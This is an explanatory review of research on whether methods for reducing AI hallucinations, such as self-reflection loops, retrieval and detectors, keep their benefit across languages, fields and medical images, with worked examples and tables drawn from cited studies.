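# Do methods for reducing AI hallucination that work on English medical questions also work in other languages, other fields and with images?

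## What it means for a factuality method to transfer

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes write statements that read well but are false, which researchers call hallucinations. Many of the methods for reducing them were developed for medical questions, where a wrong dose or an overlooked allergy can injure someone. Most of those questions were in English, and *Can We Trust AI Doctors?* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of medical hallucination, found that research had focused mainly on that language. Separate tests are needed to find out whether the methods would also help a patient who writes in Bengali, a lawyer looking for precedents or a radiologist with a scan.

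### False answers and what to do about them

Merriam-Webster, quoted in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), defines a hallucination as "a plausible but false or misleading response generated by an artificial intelligence algorithm." *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a 24-year-old woman, 28 weeks pregnant, who comes to an emergency department with fever and chills. Staff take a sample to test for Lyme disease, and a model recommends tetracycline as the next step. Tetracycline is the wrong choice here, while amoxicillin is safe and effective in pregnancy. The wording of the recommendation doesn't reveal the mistake, so a reader has to know the pharmacology to catch it.

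Other hallucinations misrepresent a particular document or picture. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, someone asks whether a chest X-ray shows infiltrates, which are patches of abnormal material in the lung. The model answers yes, although there are none, and adds that the heart is slightly enlarged. Surveys such as *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) distinguish errors of factuality, judged against the world, from errors of faithfulness, judged against the source. In the broad sense, a hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is either false or unsupported by the source or image it should be based on. A factuality method is any technique meant to reduce or flag hallucinations.

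Mitigation methods reduce hallucinations by changing what the model writes. Detection methods leave the answer unchanged and attach a warning, usually a score. A hospital with a good detector still has to decide what to do with a flagged answer, such as discard it or pass it to a clinician.

One mitigation method, self-reflection, has a model score and rewrite its own draft until the score passes a threshold. Ji and colleagues tested such a loop on five English medical datasets in 2023. Retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), finds documents and gives them to the model with the question. Further training adjusts the model itself, using data such as medical text or pairs of better and worse answers. Other methods change how the model picks its next word. DoLa, for example, chooses words using the difference between their probabilities in the late layers of the network and in earlier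 layers. Alansari and Luqman report that it raised truthfulness scores by 12 to 17% on TruthfulQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that invite common misconceptions.

One way to detect hallucinations is with a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether its answer is false. Another is repeated sampling, which puts the same question to the model several times and treats disagreement as a warning sign. Semantic entropy, a version of repeated sampling, measures how much the meaning of the answers varies. Repeated sampling misses confident errors, because a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times looks reliable.

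### What can change: language, field and input

A method transfers if it keeps its benefit when the language, the field or the type of input changes. Each of these changes can make the method fail in a different way.

English and German are high-resource languages, meaning that a great deal of text is available for training models. Low-resource languages, such as Basque, Kazakh and Bengali, have little. Bengali counts as low-resource despite its very large number of speakers because the term refers to the amount of text. *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a classification with six resource levels in which 88% of the world's languages are in the lowest.

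Models tend to get facts wrong when their training text rarely mentions them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examines facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. After initial training, a model's expected error rate on such facts is at least the share of them that appeared exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays appeared once, the model should get at least 20% wrong. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, but most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing scores better. The theorem does not deal with languages, but the same reasoning plausibly applies to them, because a drug interaction described on thousands of English pages may appear on one Kazakh page or none. Models carry some knowledge over from English, but not reliably. Alansari and Luqman note that a model can answer a question correctly in English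 and fail on it in Swahili. A self-reflection loop in Swahili would then check the draft against the same faulty recall that produced it.

The way models split text also puts languages other than English at a disadvantage. Models read text as tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary. The usual way to build that vocabulary, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters, merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. Because English dominates the text used to build the vocabulary, common English words end up as single tokens, while a Bengali word may be split into many. Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, counted the tokens in 997 sentences and their translations. The table gives each language's average number of tokens per English token.

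| Model | Urdu | Hindi | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 4.43 | 4.83 | 5.89 |
| Llama 3 | 3.13 | 2.56 | 5.85 |
| GPT-4o | 1.68 | 1.59 | 1.72 |

These models date from 2022 to 2024, and improvement since then has been uneven. *To Each Language Its Tokenizer* (2026) uses a different baseline, a vocabulary built only for the language being tested. Compared with a Telugu-only vocabulary, Google's Gemma 3 needs 1.61 times as many tokens for Telugu, and Alibaba's Qwen3 needs 6.33 times as many.

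It is hard to say how much splitting words into more tokens harms accuracy. Lundin and colleagues compared tokens per word with accuracy for ten models on school and law questions in 16 African languages. Accuracy was lower with more tokens per word in all 50 combinations of model and subject, but only 12 of these results remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In those 12, accuracy was 8 to 18.5 percentage points lower for each extra token per word. Languages whose words are split into many tokens also have little training text, and Lundin and colleagues say they cannot separate the two causes.

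A factuality method adds its own requirements. Retrieval needs trustworthy documents that the model can use, and there may be few in the patient's language. A probe trained on English answers reads the model's internal activity, which may be different when the model works in Urdu. Semantic entropy needs a tool that can detect whether two Urdu sentences mean the same thing.

When a method moves to another field, the language stays the same but the terminology and sources change. Zhu and colleagues describe medical detectors that rely on structured clinical knowledge, such as organised vocabularies of diseases and drugs and the relations between them. That knowledge is no help in checking a contract. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* describes lawyers whom a court fined $5,000 for submitting invented cases that they believed to be real; a detector for that error needs a database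 of judgments. Self-reflection and repeated sampling might transfer better, since nothing in their procedure is specific to medicine. Further training seems less likely to transfer. Alansari and Luqman conclude that it works well in fields with carefully chosen training data but generalises poorly to unseen fields.

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. When a question is about an image, the evidence for the answer is in the image rather than the text. A textbook passage can describe what pneumonia looks like on an X-ray, but the model has to judge from a patient's own X-ray whether that patient has it. A loop that rereads only the draft answer can make the answer more coherent without checking it against the image.

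Accuracy alone may not show whether a model uses the image. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues tested several systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. A medical model that received only the text of the questions scored 55.3%, higher than two of the systems that also received the image. One system answered yes whatever the image showed. Four others did use the image, but about half of their correct answers stayed the same when the researchers swapped in an X-ray for which the opposite answer was right. In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi reports a more extreme result, in which a model ranked first on a standard set of chest X-ray questions without access to any image. So a method could raise the score on such a test by improving a model's guesses without improving how well it reads images.

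### Level, gain and AUROC

Level is how accurate the answers are, and gain is how much the method improves that accuracy. One can easily be high while the other is low, as in these invented figures.

| Invented example | English | Urdu |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per 100 answers without the method | 40 | 70 |
| Errors per 100 answers with the method | 30 | 60 |
| Gain in points | 10 | 10 |
| Gain as a share of the original errors | 25% | 14% |

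One researcher could report that the method transferred in full, because it removed ten errors in each language. Another could report that it lost almost half its strength, because it removed a smaller share of the Urdu errors. Both would be right about the gain, but the Urdu speaker would still receive twice as many wrong answers as the English speaker.

Levels can differ widely between languages before any method is applied. In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, Thoresen and Smart (2026) had five models answer questions about Wikipedia articles in four languages. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), included at least one unsupported token in 3% of its English answers and 19% of its Icelandic answers. Thoresen and Smart applied no mitigation, so these figures don't measure gain.

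Detectors need a different measure, because they do not change the number of errors. The usual one is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector ranks a random false answer as more suspect than a random true one. For example, a detector might give two false answers suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three true answers scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The false answer at 0.9 outranks all three true ones, and the one at 0.4 outranks two of them. Five of the six pairs of a false and a true answer are therefore in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

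AUROC measures only ranking, so a detector can have the same AUROC in a new setting and still work less well there. If every score, on a scale from 0 to 1, were half as high in Urdu, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but a hospital that flags scores above 0.5, a threshold set on English data, would flag nothing. Even if the detector flags the same shares of true and false answers, more of the answers that pass will be false where errors are more common. Suppose it flags 80% of false answers and, by mistake, 20% of true ones. If 10 answers in 100 are false, about 3% of those that pass are false. If 60 in 100 are false, this rises to 27%.

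Even within English, a detector's AUROC can fall sharply from one dataset to another. In the results that Alansari and Luqman collected, one detector scored 0.99 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 0.53 on the question-answering part of HaluEval, a set built to test hallucination detection. If a detector scores lower in another language than in English and the questions also differ, the language may therefore not be the cause.

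### What can distort a comparison

The cleanest way to test the effect of language is to ask the same questions in several languages, so that only the language differs. In practice, translation often changes more than the language. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) examined 250 school mathematics problems that professional translators had put into ten languages. OpenAI's GPT-5 appeared to score 17.6 percentage points lower in French than in English. But some translations had changed the question's meaning. One German version asked how many girls were in the scouts, while the English asked how many were not. The scoring script also misread French numbers, in which 2.000 means two thousand. After the researchers fixed both problems, the gap fell to 1.2 points. Such fixes may make less difference for medical questions, because these were mathematics problems with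 numerical answers, but a missing "not" would invalidate a medical question too.

*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) linked translation errors in machine-translated tests in European languages to drops in accuracy of about 6 to 8 points. The errors mostly lowered scores without changing which model came out ahead. They can also hide some of a factuality method's benefit. If a bad translation has changed the correct answer, the model will be marked wrong even after a good method corrects its response, so the method's gain will look smaller than it is. Even a flawless translation can lack cultural and professional context, which *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) lists among the difficulties of comparing languages.

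Room for improvement is another confound. A model that already answers 95% of English questions correctly can gain at most five points, while the same model at 60% in Kazakh can gain up to forty. A larger gain in Kazakh might therefore have little to do with how well the method suits the language. Kim and colleagues saw something similar across generations of models in English. Newer models started with fewer hallucinations and made moderate gains from step-by-step reasoning, while older models started with more and sometimes benefited from different remedies.

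Model size also matters, partly because it changes the gap between languages. In Thoresen and Smart's tests, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters produced unsupported material in 52% of Danish answers and 7% of English ones. The figures were 12% and 2% for the version with 14 billion parameters. A researcher who tried a method only on the small model would face a language gap of 45 percentage points, compared with 10 in the larger one. Size is not the only factor, since the 14-billion-parameter model did better in German than models several times larger.

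Finally, the method used to judge which answers are false may be more reliable in some languages than in others. Thoresen and Smart warn that their classifier may raise more false alarms in lower-resource languages, where its training data are noisier. In the mathematics tests of Peter and colleagues, Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters scored 45.2% in Bengali at first and 91.2% after the repairs, mainly because the original scoring had missed answers written in Bengali numerals.

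## A self-reflection loop tested on five English medical datasets

An early attempt to reduce hallucinations in medical answers used nothing but the model's own knowledge. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models via Self-Reflection*, had a model write notes on a question, score and improve them, and only then answer. They tested it on English medical questions, "limiting the generalizability to other languages, domains, and modalities", as they put it themselves. (Modalities are types of input, such as images.)

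Ji and colleagues began by reading 250 direct answers from five models. One answer stated that Noonan syndrome, a genetic condition, is not hereditary and comes from a mutation that occurs sporadically. In fact, each child of a person with the syndrome has a 50% chance of inheriting it. Other answers were irrelevant. For a question about whether repeat heart operations benefit people in their eighties, one model's answer recommended vitamin C for giving up smoking. Ji and colleagues counted both kinds of error as hallucinations. They also found that the diseases in problematic answers had rarer names, judging by Google's counts of words in printed books, which fits the argument that models get rarely mentioned facts wrong.

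### How the three loops work

In the first loop, the model writes a passage of background knowledge and gives it a factuality score:

F(k | D, Q) = Σₜ log P(kₜ | k₁ … kₜ₋₁, T(D, Q))

Here k is the passage, made up of tokens k₁, k₂, …, Q is the question, and D is a few worked examples. T is a prompt that combines the question and examples with a definition of factuality. The model computes each token's probability given everything before it, and the score is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. Suppose a three-token passage has probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Their natural logarithms, −0.11, −0.22 and −0.69, add up to −1.02. The threshold was −1.0, so this passage would narrowly fail. The loop would then give the model the score and a statement that empirical evidence does not strongly support the passage, and the model would rewrite it.

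The published formula is a sum, but the threshold of −1.0 probably applies to an average per token. It would be extremely strict for a sum, because a passage of 100 tokens would pass only if the model gave its tokens a typical probability of at least 0.99.

Once the background passes, the second loop begins with the model answering the question from it. An automatic scorer called CTRLEval uses fill-in-the-blank tasks to rate how consistent the answer is with the background. If the score is below −5.0, the model rewrites the answer. The third loop compares the answer with the question using sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. If the similarity is under 0.8, the whole procedure starts again. Each loop runs at most three times, except for ChatGPT on one dataset.

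For the Noonan question, this could work well if the model's notes give the correct inheritance pattern but its answer contradicts them, because the second loop compares the two. But the factuality score measures how probable the model rates a passage, not whether it is true. If the model confidently writes in its notes that Noonan syndrome arises only sporadically, an answer repeating this would be consistent with the notes and relevant to the question. It could pass all three checks, since none of them uses an outside source.

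### Large gains on one measure, small gains on another

The five models were ChatGPT, two general open models (Vicuna and Alpaca-LoRA) and two models with extra medical training (MedAlpaca and Robin-medical). The open models each had 7 billion parameters. Robin-medical wrote such poor answers that Ji and colleagues left it out of the loop. When asked who can get eczema, for example, it wrote a list of multiple-choice options and picked A.

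The other four models answered questions from five datasets, with and without the loop. For the main measure, entailment, a biomedical language model scored each answer 1 if it followed logically from a reference text, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it contradicted the text. The table shows the average scores for two of the models.

| Dataset | Vicuna, direct | Vicuna, loop | ChatGPT, direct | ChatGPT, loop |
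|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA (research questions) | .468 | .638 | .585 | .682 |
| LiveMedQA2017 | .548 | .673 | .644 | .846 |
| MEDIQA2019 | .840 | .893 | .747 | .807 |
| MASH-QA | .810 | .838 | .769 | .790 |
| MedQuAD | .841 | .850 | .800 | .832 |

Every score rose, by .009 to .202, and the largest gains came on the two datasets where the models started lowest. Alpaca-LoRA, the model that started lowest, rose from .094 to .464 on PubMedQA. So even within one language and field, the gain depended heavily on the questions and on how much room there was to improve.

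Human raters found a much smaller difference. On PubMedQA, crowd workers marked a sentence as fact-inconsistent if the reference material contradicted it or could not confirm it. The share of such sentences fell from 8.69% to 7.38% for Vicuna (a relative reduction of 15%) and from 8.06% to 6.33% for ChatGPT (21%). The sample was small. For Vicuna, the raters saw 50 direct answers and 50 from the loop, so if an answer averaged five sentences, the loop produced about three fewer inconsistent sentences. The stated recruitment criteria covered the workers' location and their record on the platform, but not medical training.

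The two measures can diverge because a vague answer scores 0 for entailment even if it contains nothing false. Without the loop, Vicuna answered one question with a letter that began "Dear Nadine" and went on to discuss experiments on male rats. With the loop, it wrote a relevant paragraph about differences between men and women after severe blood loss, but left out the study's finding that something other than sex hormones probably explains them. In another case, the loop corrected a factual error. Vicuna's first answer expressed doubt that carbon dioxide in exhaled breath tracks carbon dioxide in the blood of extremely premature babies, but its answer with the loop correctly stated that the two correlate.

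To find out which parts mattered, Ji and colleagues removed them one at a time. These are again entailment scores on PubMedQA.

| Version | Vicuna | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | .468 | .585 |
| Background first, no scoring or rewriting | .452 | .518 |
| Loop with a general request to refine | .494 | .552 |
| Loop that names the fault but gives no score | .632 | .671 |
| Full loop | .638 | .682 |

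Having the models write background first without checking it worked slightly worse than having them answer directly. Asking them in general terms to refine their text barely helped Vicuna, and ChatGPT still did worse than when it answered directly. Most of the benefit came from telling the models what was wrong, for example that evidence did not support the passage. Including a numerical score added little.

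CTRLEval scores improved in most cases too, but CTRLEval is also the scorer inside the second loop, so some improvement is built into the design. How often that loop did anything is unclear. The average CTRLEval scores of the four models' direct answers already lay between −1.66 and −3.30, comfortably above the threshold of −5.0. If scores inside the loop were similar, the consistency check rarely forced a rewrite. (Other weaknesses of automatic measures come up in the section on the tools that decide what counts as a hallucination.)

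### What ties the loop to English, medicine and text

The general recipe of writing, scoring and rewriting could apply to anything. The parts that Ji and colleagues used are more specific.

| Part | Tie to English | Tie to medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples for the factuality score | Questions and passages in English | Heart disease, smoking, daily aspirin |
| Instructions to the model | Written in English | Refer to the best available medical knowledge |
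| CTRLEval and sentence embeddings | Both score English text | None obvious |
| Thresholds | Used only with English text | Used only with medical questions |
| Entailment model (in the test, outside the loop) | Compares English texts | Trained on biomedical text |
| Human raters (in the test) | Recruited in four mainly English-speaking countries | Used medical reference pages |

All of these parts take only text, not images. The examples and instructions would be easy to translate or replace. For example, a lawyer could swap the aspirin example for one about contracts. The thresholds would be harder to adapt, because a log-probability depends on the language as well as the content.

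Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?*, translated mathematics solutions in which a mistake is noticed and corrected from English into Korean. They then computed nearly the same quantity as the factuality score, but averaged per token and with the sign reversed, so a higher number means that the model finds the text less probable. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, it was 2.7 in English and 5.8 in Korean. The gap was much smaller on general-knowledge questions, at 2.2 in English and 2.5 in Korean. With a threshold between the two values for corrected solutions, the English version would typically pass while the Korean one went back for rewriting, although the mathematics was the same. A user of the loop would therefore have to set new thresholds for each language, and perhaps for each kind of question.

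### Reviewing answers in other languages

Nobody appears to have tested the three-loop procedure itself outside English medicine. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CCL-XCoT*, argue that it would generalise poorly because it relies on reasoning and world knowledge, which are often weaker in low-resource languages. They didn't run it, but they tested a related method, Chain-of-Verification, in which a model writes questions to check its own claims and answers them before giving its final response.

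The test used 500 questions about Singaporean culture in Chinese, Malay and Tamil, and language experts judged the answers. The models had received the relevant kind of cultural knowledge only in English. For Gemma 7B, Chain-of-Verification raised the share of complete and error-free answers from 9% to 12% in Chinese, from 16% to 19% in Malay and from 1% to 3% in Tamil. Llama 3.1 8B gained between two and six points. Zheng and colleagues raised Gemma's shares much further, to 48%, 55% and 38%, by training it to reason and answer in English first and then reply in the user's language. Much of the knowledge was therefore already in the model, but reviewing a draft mostly failed to bring it out. Zheng and colleagues don't report Chain-of-Verification's gains in English on these questions, so its small gains in the other languages can't be attributed to language alone.

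A review can only help if the model can tell a bad answer from a good one, and this ability has had more multilingual testing than the full cycle of revision. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) had models judge their own answers and withhold the doubtful ones. A decision counted as correct if the model withheld a wrong answer or gave a right one. With plain self-reflection, GPT-4 made the correct decision 68.6% of the time in high-resource languages and 58.9% in low-resource ones on a test of general knowledge. On a test of common sense, it scored 65.8% and 44.9%, the latter below the 50% expected from chance. Both tests were machine-translated, so translation errors may account for some of the gap.

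Feng and colleagues also found a partial remedy, in which GPT-4 wrote three pieces of feedback on its answer before deciding. The feedback was in languages related to that of the question, for example by geography or grammar. In low-resource languages, 67.8% of decisions were then correct on general knowledge and 59.2% on common sense, compared with 61.7% and 42.1% when the feedback was in English. English is evidently not always the best language for reviewing answers, even though it worked well for producing them in Singapore.

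Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) tested ten more recent open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*. The models answered questions in six languages and then judged whether their answers were true, with the probability they gave to "True" taken as their confidence. Yeom and colleagues varied the languages of the question, the answer and the checking instruction separately. On both sets of free-text questions, nearly every model was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones when it was asked to answer in the language of the question or the checking instruction.

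Changing only the language of the instruction, with the answers held fixed, also changed the models' confidence scores. The average gap between confidence and accuracy shifted by up to 0.04. This shift was small compared with the gap itself, which averaged between 0.27 and 0.37, so the confidence scores were a poor guide to accuracy in any language. Still, a loop with a fixed confidence threshold could accept an answer under an English instruction and reject the same answer under a Hindi one.

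Even when a model detects an error, it may fail to correct it. Kim, Lee and colleagues gave models 100 of their own failed solutions from each of two sets of Korean mathematics problems, after a round of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Llama 3.1 8B truly corrected 4% and 6% of them, and Qwen2.5 7B 7% and 10%. The newer Qwen3 8B corrected 2% on the easier set and 29% on the harder one. The experiment had no English counterpart, so it shows little self-correction in Korean but does not measure how much self-correction declines from English to Korean.

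### When a second look helps and when it does harm

*The Dawn After the Dark* (2024) comes closest to isolating the effect of the field. It tested one simple review procedure, with up to five rounds, on questions about biomedicine, finance, science, education and open-domain facts. Each of three sizes of Llama 2 reviewed its own answers. Reviewing reduced hallucinations in the model with 70 billion parameters, slightly in finance and science and a good deal in the open domain. It could increase them in the models with 7 and 13 billion, because these models misjudged correct answers and replaced them with false ones. The earlier medical loop, however, helped models with 7 billion parameters. A likely reason is that it supplied outside scores and identified the fault, while here the model had to find errors without help.

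*HaluEval-Wild* (2024) supports that explanation. On difficult queries from ordinary users, self-reflection generally lowered the hallucination rate, especially when the prompt described the type of hallucination to look for. Similarly, *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026) cites earlier research in which finding the mistake was harder than correcting it.

Medical questions remain a mixed case with stronger models. Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?*, had GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini review their reasoning on multiple-choice questions up to ten times. On US licensing questions, GPT-4o rose from 87.8% to 88.8% and the smaller model from 74.8% to 76.0%. On PubMedQA, however, they fell from 70.8% to 69.0% and from 71.6% to 69.6%. A third set, from Spanish specialist exams, showed no change for the smaller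 model and a slight fall for GPT-4o. (The prompts' language isn't stated, so this is no test of Spanish.)

Vicuna had gained most on PubMedQA in 2023, but that test scored free-text answers for entailment, while this one scored a choice between fixed options. An answer can become more complete and better supported without changing the choice. The differences are also small, since 1.8 points on 500 questions is nine questions. GPT-4o rated its first answer satisfactory over 85% of the time on each dataset, which left little room for the loop to improve or worsen the results.

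How easily a model can check the answer seems to matter most. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, compared logic puzzles called SAT with Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert questions. Solving a SAT puzzle means finding a combination of true and false values that meets a list of conditions. A solution is hard to find but simple to check. The table gives the percentage of all questions on which a review turned a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong.

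| Model | SAT, fixed | SAT, broken | HLE, fixed | HLE, broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5 | 2.1 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5 | 0.4 | 15.0 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6 | 0.4 | 15.5 | 8.5 |
| Gemini Pro (two versions) | 3.0 | 0.0 | 10.6 | 9.3 |

On the puzzles, the models corrected many wrong answers and changed almost no right answers to wrong ones. On the expert questions, they spoiled more than half as many answers as they corrected, and for Gemini Pro the two numbers were nearly equal. Claude Haiku started with only 11% right and changed most of those to wrong answers, though at that level many of its correct answers were probably lucky guesses. Across about 23 smaller tasks in another benchmark, Stav and colleagues found larger gains on more verifiable tasks, with a correlation of 0.65. Asking whether a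 syndrome is hereditary is more like the expert questions than the puzzles, because nothing in the question lets a model work out that its answer is false.

The role of model strength is less clear. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes research in which weaker models corrected a higher share of their own errors than stronger models, whose remaining errors were deeper. This is compatible with small Llama models getting worse overall, because a model that changes its answers often will correct more errors and also introduce more. In *RealCritic* (2025), OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, was the only model tested that improved by criticising its own answers. But reasoning models already revise as they work, so a separate review may add less. Stav and colleagues offer this as one explanation for Gemini Pro's smaller gains.

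Prompt wording and randomness may also matter. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argues that self-correction works when prompts are neutral and the temperature, which controls how random the output is, is zero. The 2023 medical loop met neither condition, since it ran its open models at a temperature of 1.0 and told them that their drafts had failed. It still improved their scores, so these conditions can't be necessary for every kind of loop. *MedReflect* (2025) instead trains reflection into the model and reports significant improvements on several medical question sets, though the answers are longer and slower.

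### Reviewing answers about images

The 2023 loop's checks use only text, so it would never check an answer against an image. Researchers who have adapted self-reflection to vision-language models have therefore added ways to return to the image or to test the model's description of it.

*Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) measures a model's uncertainty and uses maps of its attention to find parts of the image it has neglected, then has it look again, all without extra training. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) compares a model's long description of an image with its short yes-or-no answers about the same image. For example, a model might mention a dog in the description but answer no when asked whether there is one. The method uses these disagreements as training data, so it needs no human labels. It reduced hallucinations in several kinds of vision-language model,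 but many went undetected because the model could not recognise them, and the answers could become more cautious and less rich.

*Large Language Models Facilitate Vision Reflection in Image Classification* (2025) reports that reflection can also improve simple image recognition, and claims to be the first evidence of this. Naming what is in a picture is a much narrower task than explaining a scan, and a model can check a proposed label against the picture. Looking at a scan again would not correct a model's wrong belief about what a shadow on the lung means.

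## Health questions asked in the user's own language

To see what a method adds in another language, researchers need to know how accurate models are in that language without it. One of the largest medical tests found almost no difference in accuracy between languages. In *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis*, Chimirri, Caufield and colleagues (2025) gave two models 4,917 descriptions of patients with rare genetic diseases, in English and nine other languages, and asked them to rank the most likely diseases. The models were GPT-4o, from 2024, and Meditron3-70B, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with extra medical training.

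### Rare diseases in ten languages

The table gives the share of cases in which the correct disease ranked first or in the top three. The other languages were Chinese, Czech, Dutch, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Spanish and Turkish.

| Model and measure | English | Range of the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first | 19.9% | 16.9–20.6% |
| GPT-4o, top three | 27.0% | 25.4–28.6% |
| Meditron3-70B, first | 15.4% | 13.4–16.9% |
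| Meditron3-70B, top three | 20.9% | 19.9–24.0% |

These small differences between languages were statistically significant because there were so many cases, but they followed no consistent order. Japanese had the lowest share of correct first diagnoses with GPT-4o and the highest with Meditron3. The percentages exclude cases in which GPT-4o gave no usable list of diseases, which happened 247 times in Japanese and once in English. Counting those as failures lowers the Japanese figure from 16.9% to 16.1%.

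The prompts came from published case reports, not from patients. Curators had turned the reports into structured records using the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary of about 19,000 terms for signs of disease. The average record had 14 terms. Experts had translated the terms or checked the translations. Software then placed the terms in fixed sentences giving the patient's age and sex, when the disease began, and which signs the patient did or did not have.

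This makes the comparison unusually clean, because every version contains the same facts in equally correct wording. But it also removes most of what makes real messages hard to understand. A record might list arachnodactyly, for example, while a parent would write that the child has very long fingers, perhaps with a spelling mistake, and might not think to mention a heart problem.

The models also had to answer in English, so the main test covered reading the other languages but not writing in them. Chimirri and colleagues tested writing separately by having GPT-4o answer 100 cases each in Italian, German and Spanish, and found no consistent difference. For the main scoring, software matched each answer to a catalogue of disease names. It could not match as many as 16% of the diseases that Meditron3 named in Japanese or Chinese cases, partly because the model sometimes did not answer in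 English as instructed.

Each of the ten languages makes up at least 1% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages that is 43% English. The results are therefore weak evidence about languages with less text online, such as Basque or Bengali.

### Exams and everyday questions

A test in English and Chinese had a similar outcome. *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 public chatbots in May 2025, including GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1. They answered 150 yes-or-no questions, such as whether cranberries can prevent urinary tract infections. Two bilingual clinicians translated the questions from English, one checking the other's work by translating it back, and then graded the answers. The chatbots were right 95.3% of the time in English and 93.8% in Chinese, which was not a significant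 difference. Scores this high leave little room for a gap, but the graders also found no overall difference in precision, a score from 1 to 10 that penalised hallucinated or irrelevant material.

When a model answers the same health question in different languages, the rest of the answer can differ more than the direct answer does. Schlicht, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Provide Consistent Answers to Health-Related Questions across Languages?*, asked four models 426 health questions in English, German, Turkish and Chinese. GPT-4o divided each answer into parts and compared them with the English version. The direct answer was inconsistent with the English in 15 to 38% of cases, depending on the model and language. For the part about guidelines and evidence, the range was 38 to 78%.

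The label "inconsistent" included partial agreement and missing parts, but some differences were substantial. An English answer described three to four cups of coffee a day as moderate, while the Chinese one gave one to two. A Turkish answer said that glacier milk powder can relieve a hangover, while the English answer called it unproven. Schlicht and colleagues measured consistency, not accuracy, so their figures can't be used to tell which language had more errors.

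Most models showed a clear gap in accuracy between Arabic and English versions of the same medical exam questions. In *Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks*, Abouzahir, Ma and colleagues (2026) took multiple-choice questions originally written in Arabic, translated them into English with Google Translate, and measured how often each model chose the right option. An asterisk marks models with extra medical training.

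| Model | Arabic | English | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 62.4% | 62.9% | 0.5 |
| MedGemma 27B* | 49.2% | 52.3% | 3.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 50.3% | 57.8% | 7.5 |
| Meditron3-70B* | 50.5% | 58.8% | 8.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.1% | 57.6% | 15.5 |
| Med42-70B* | 33.6% | 53.2% | 19.6 |

Abouzahir and colleagues then looked more closely at DeepSeek-V3.2 and Med42, the best and worst of the six models in Arabic. Accuracy fell more in Arabic than in English on longer questions and on questions from later years of medical school. The models could evidently handle simple medical Arabic, so a test of short, easy questions would have understated the gap between the languages.

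Abouzahir and colleagues also asked five of the models how confident they were. Higher confidence went with lower accuracy in both languages (correlations of −0.56 in Arabic and −0.50 in English), so a user would have done worse by trusting the most confident answers than by ignoring confidence.

The gap between languages is harder to interpret for vaccine questions. In *Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge*, Chen, Wass and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 1,886 multiple-choice questions. They tested some models in October 2024 and the others in July 2025. Software extracted the chosen options, and a public-health professional audited them. Average accuracy was 86.0% in English, 83.7% in Spanish and 80.0% in Chinese.

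However, the three sets contained different questions, with 1,340 in English, 250 in Spanish and 296 in Chinese. The English set drew partly on questionnaires in research papers, which the models answered less accurately than questions from health authorities. Gemini 1.5 Pro also lowered the Chinese average. It scored 88.4% in English and 45.5% in Chinese, and without it the Chinese average would be 82.9%. Chen and colleagues' statistical models give conflicting results on whether the language differences in the full set are significant.

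They therefore also gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 100 questions with matching content in all three languages. Neither model showed a significant gap, though 100 questions may be too few to detect a difference of a few points. The few questions on which a model's answers differed between languages were mostly about safety and dosing, where a mistake can do the most harm.

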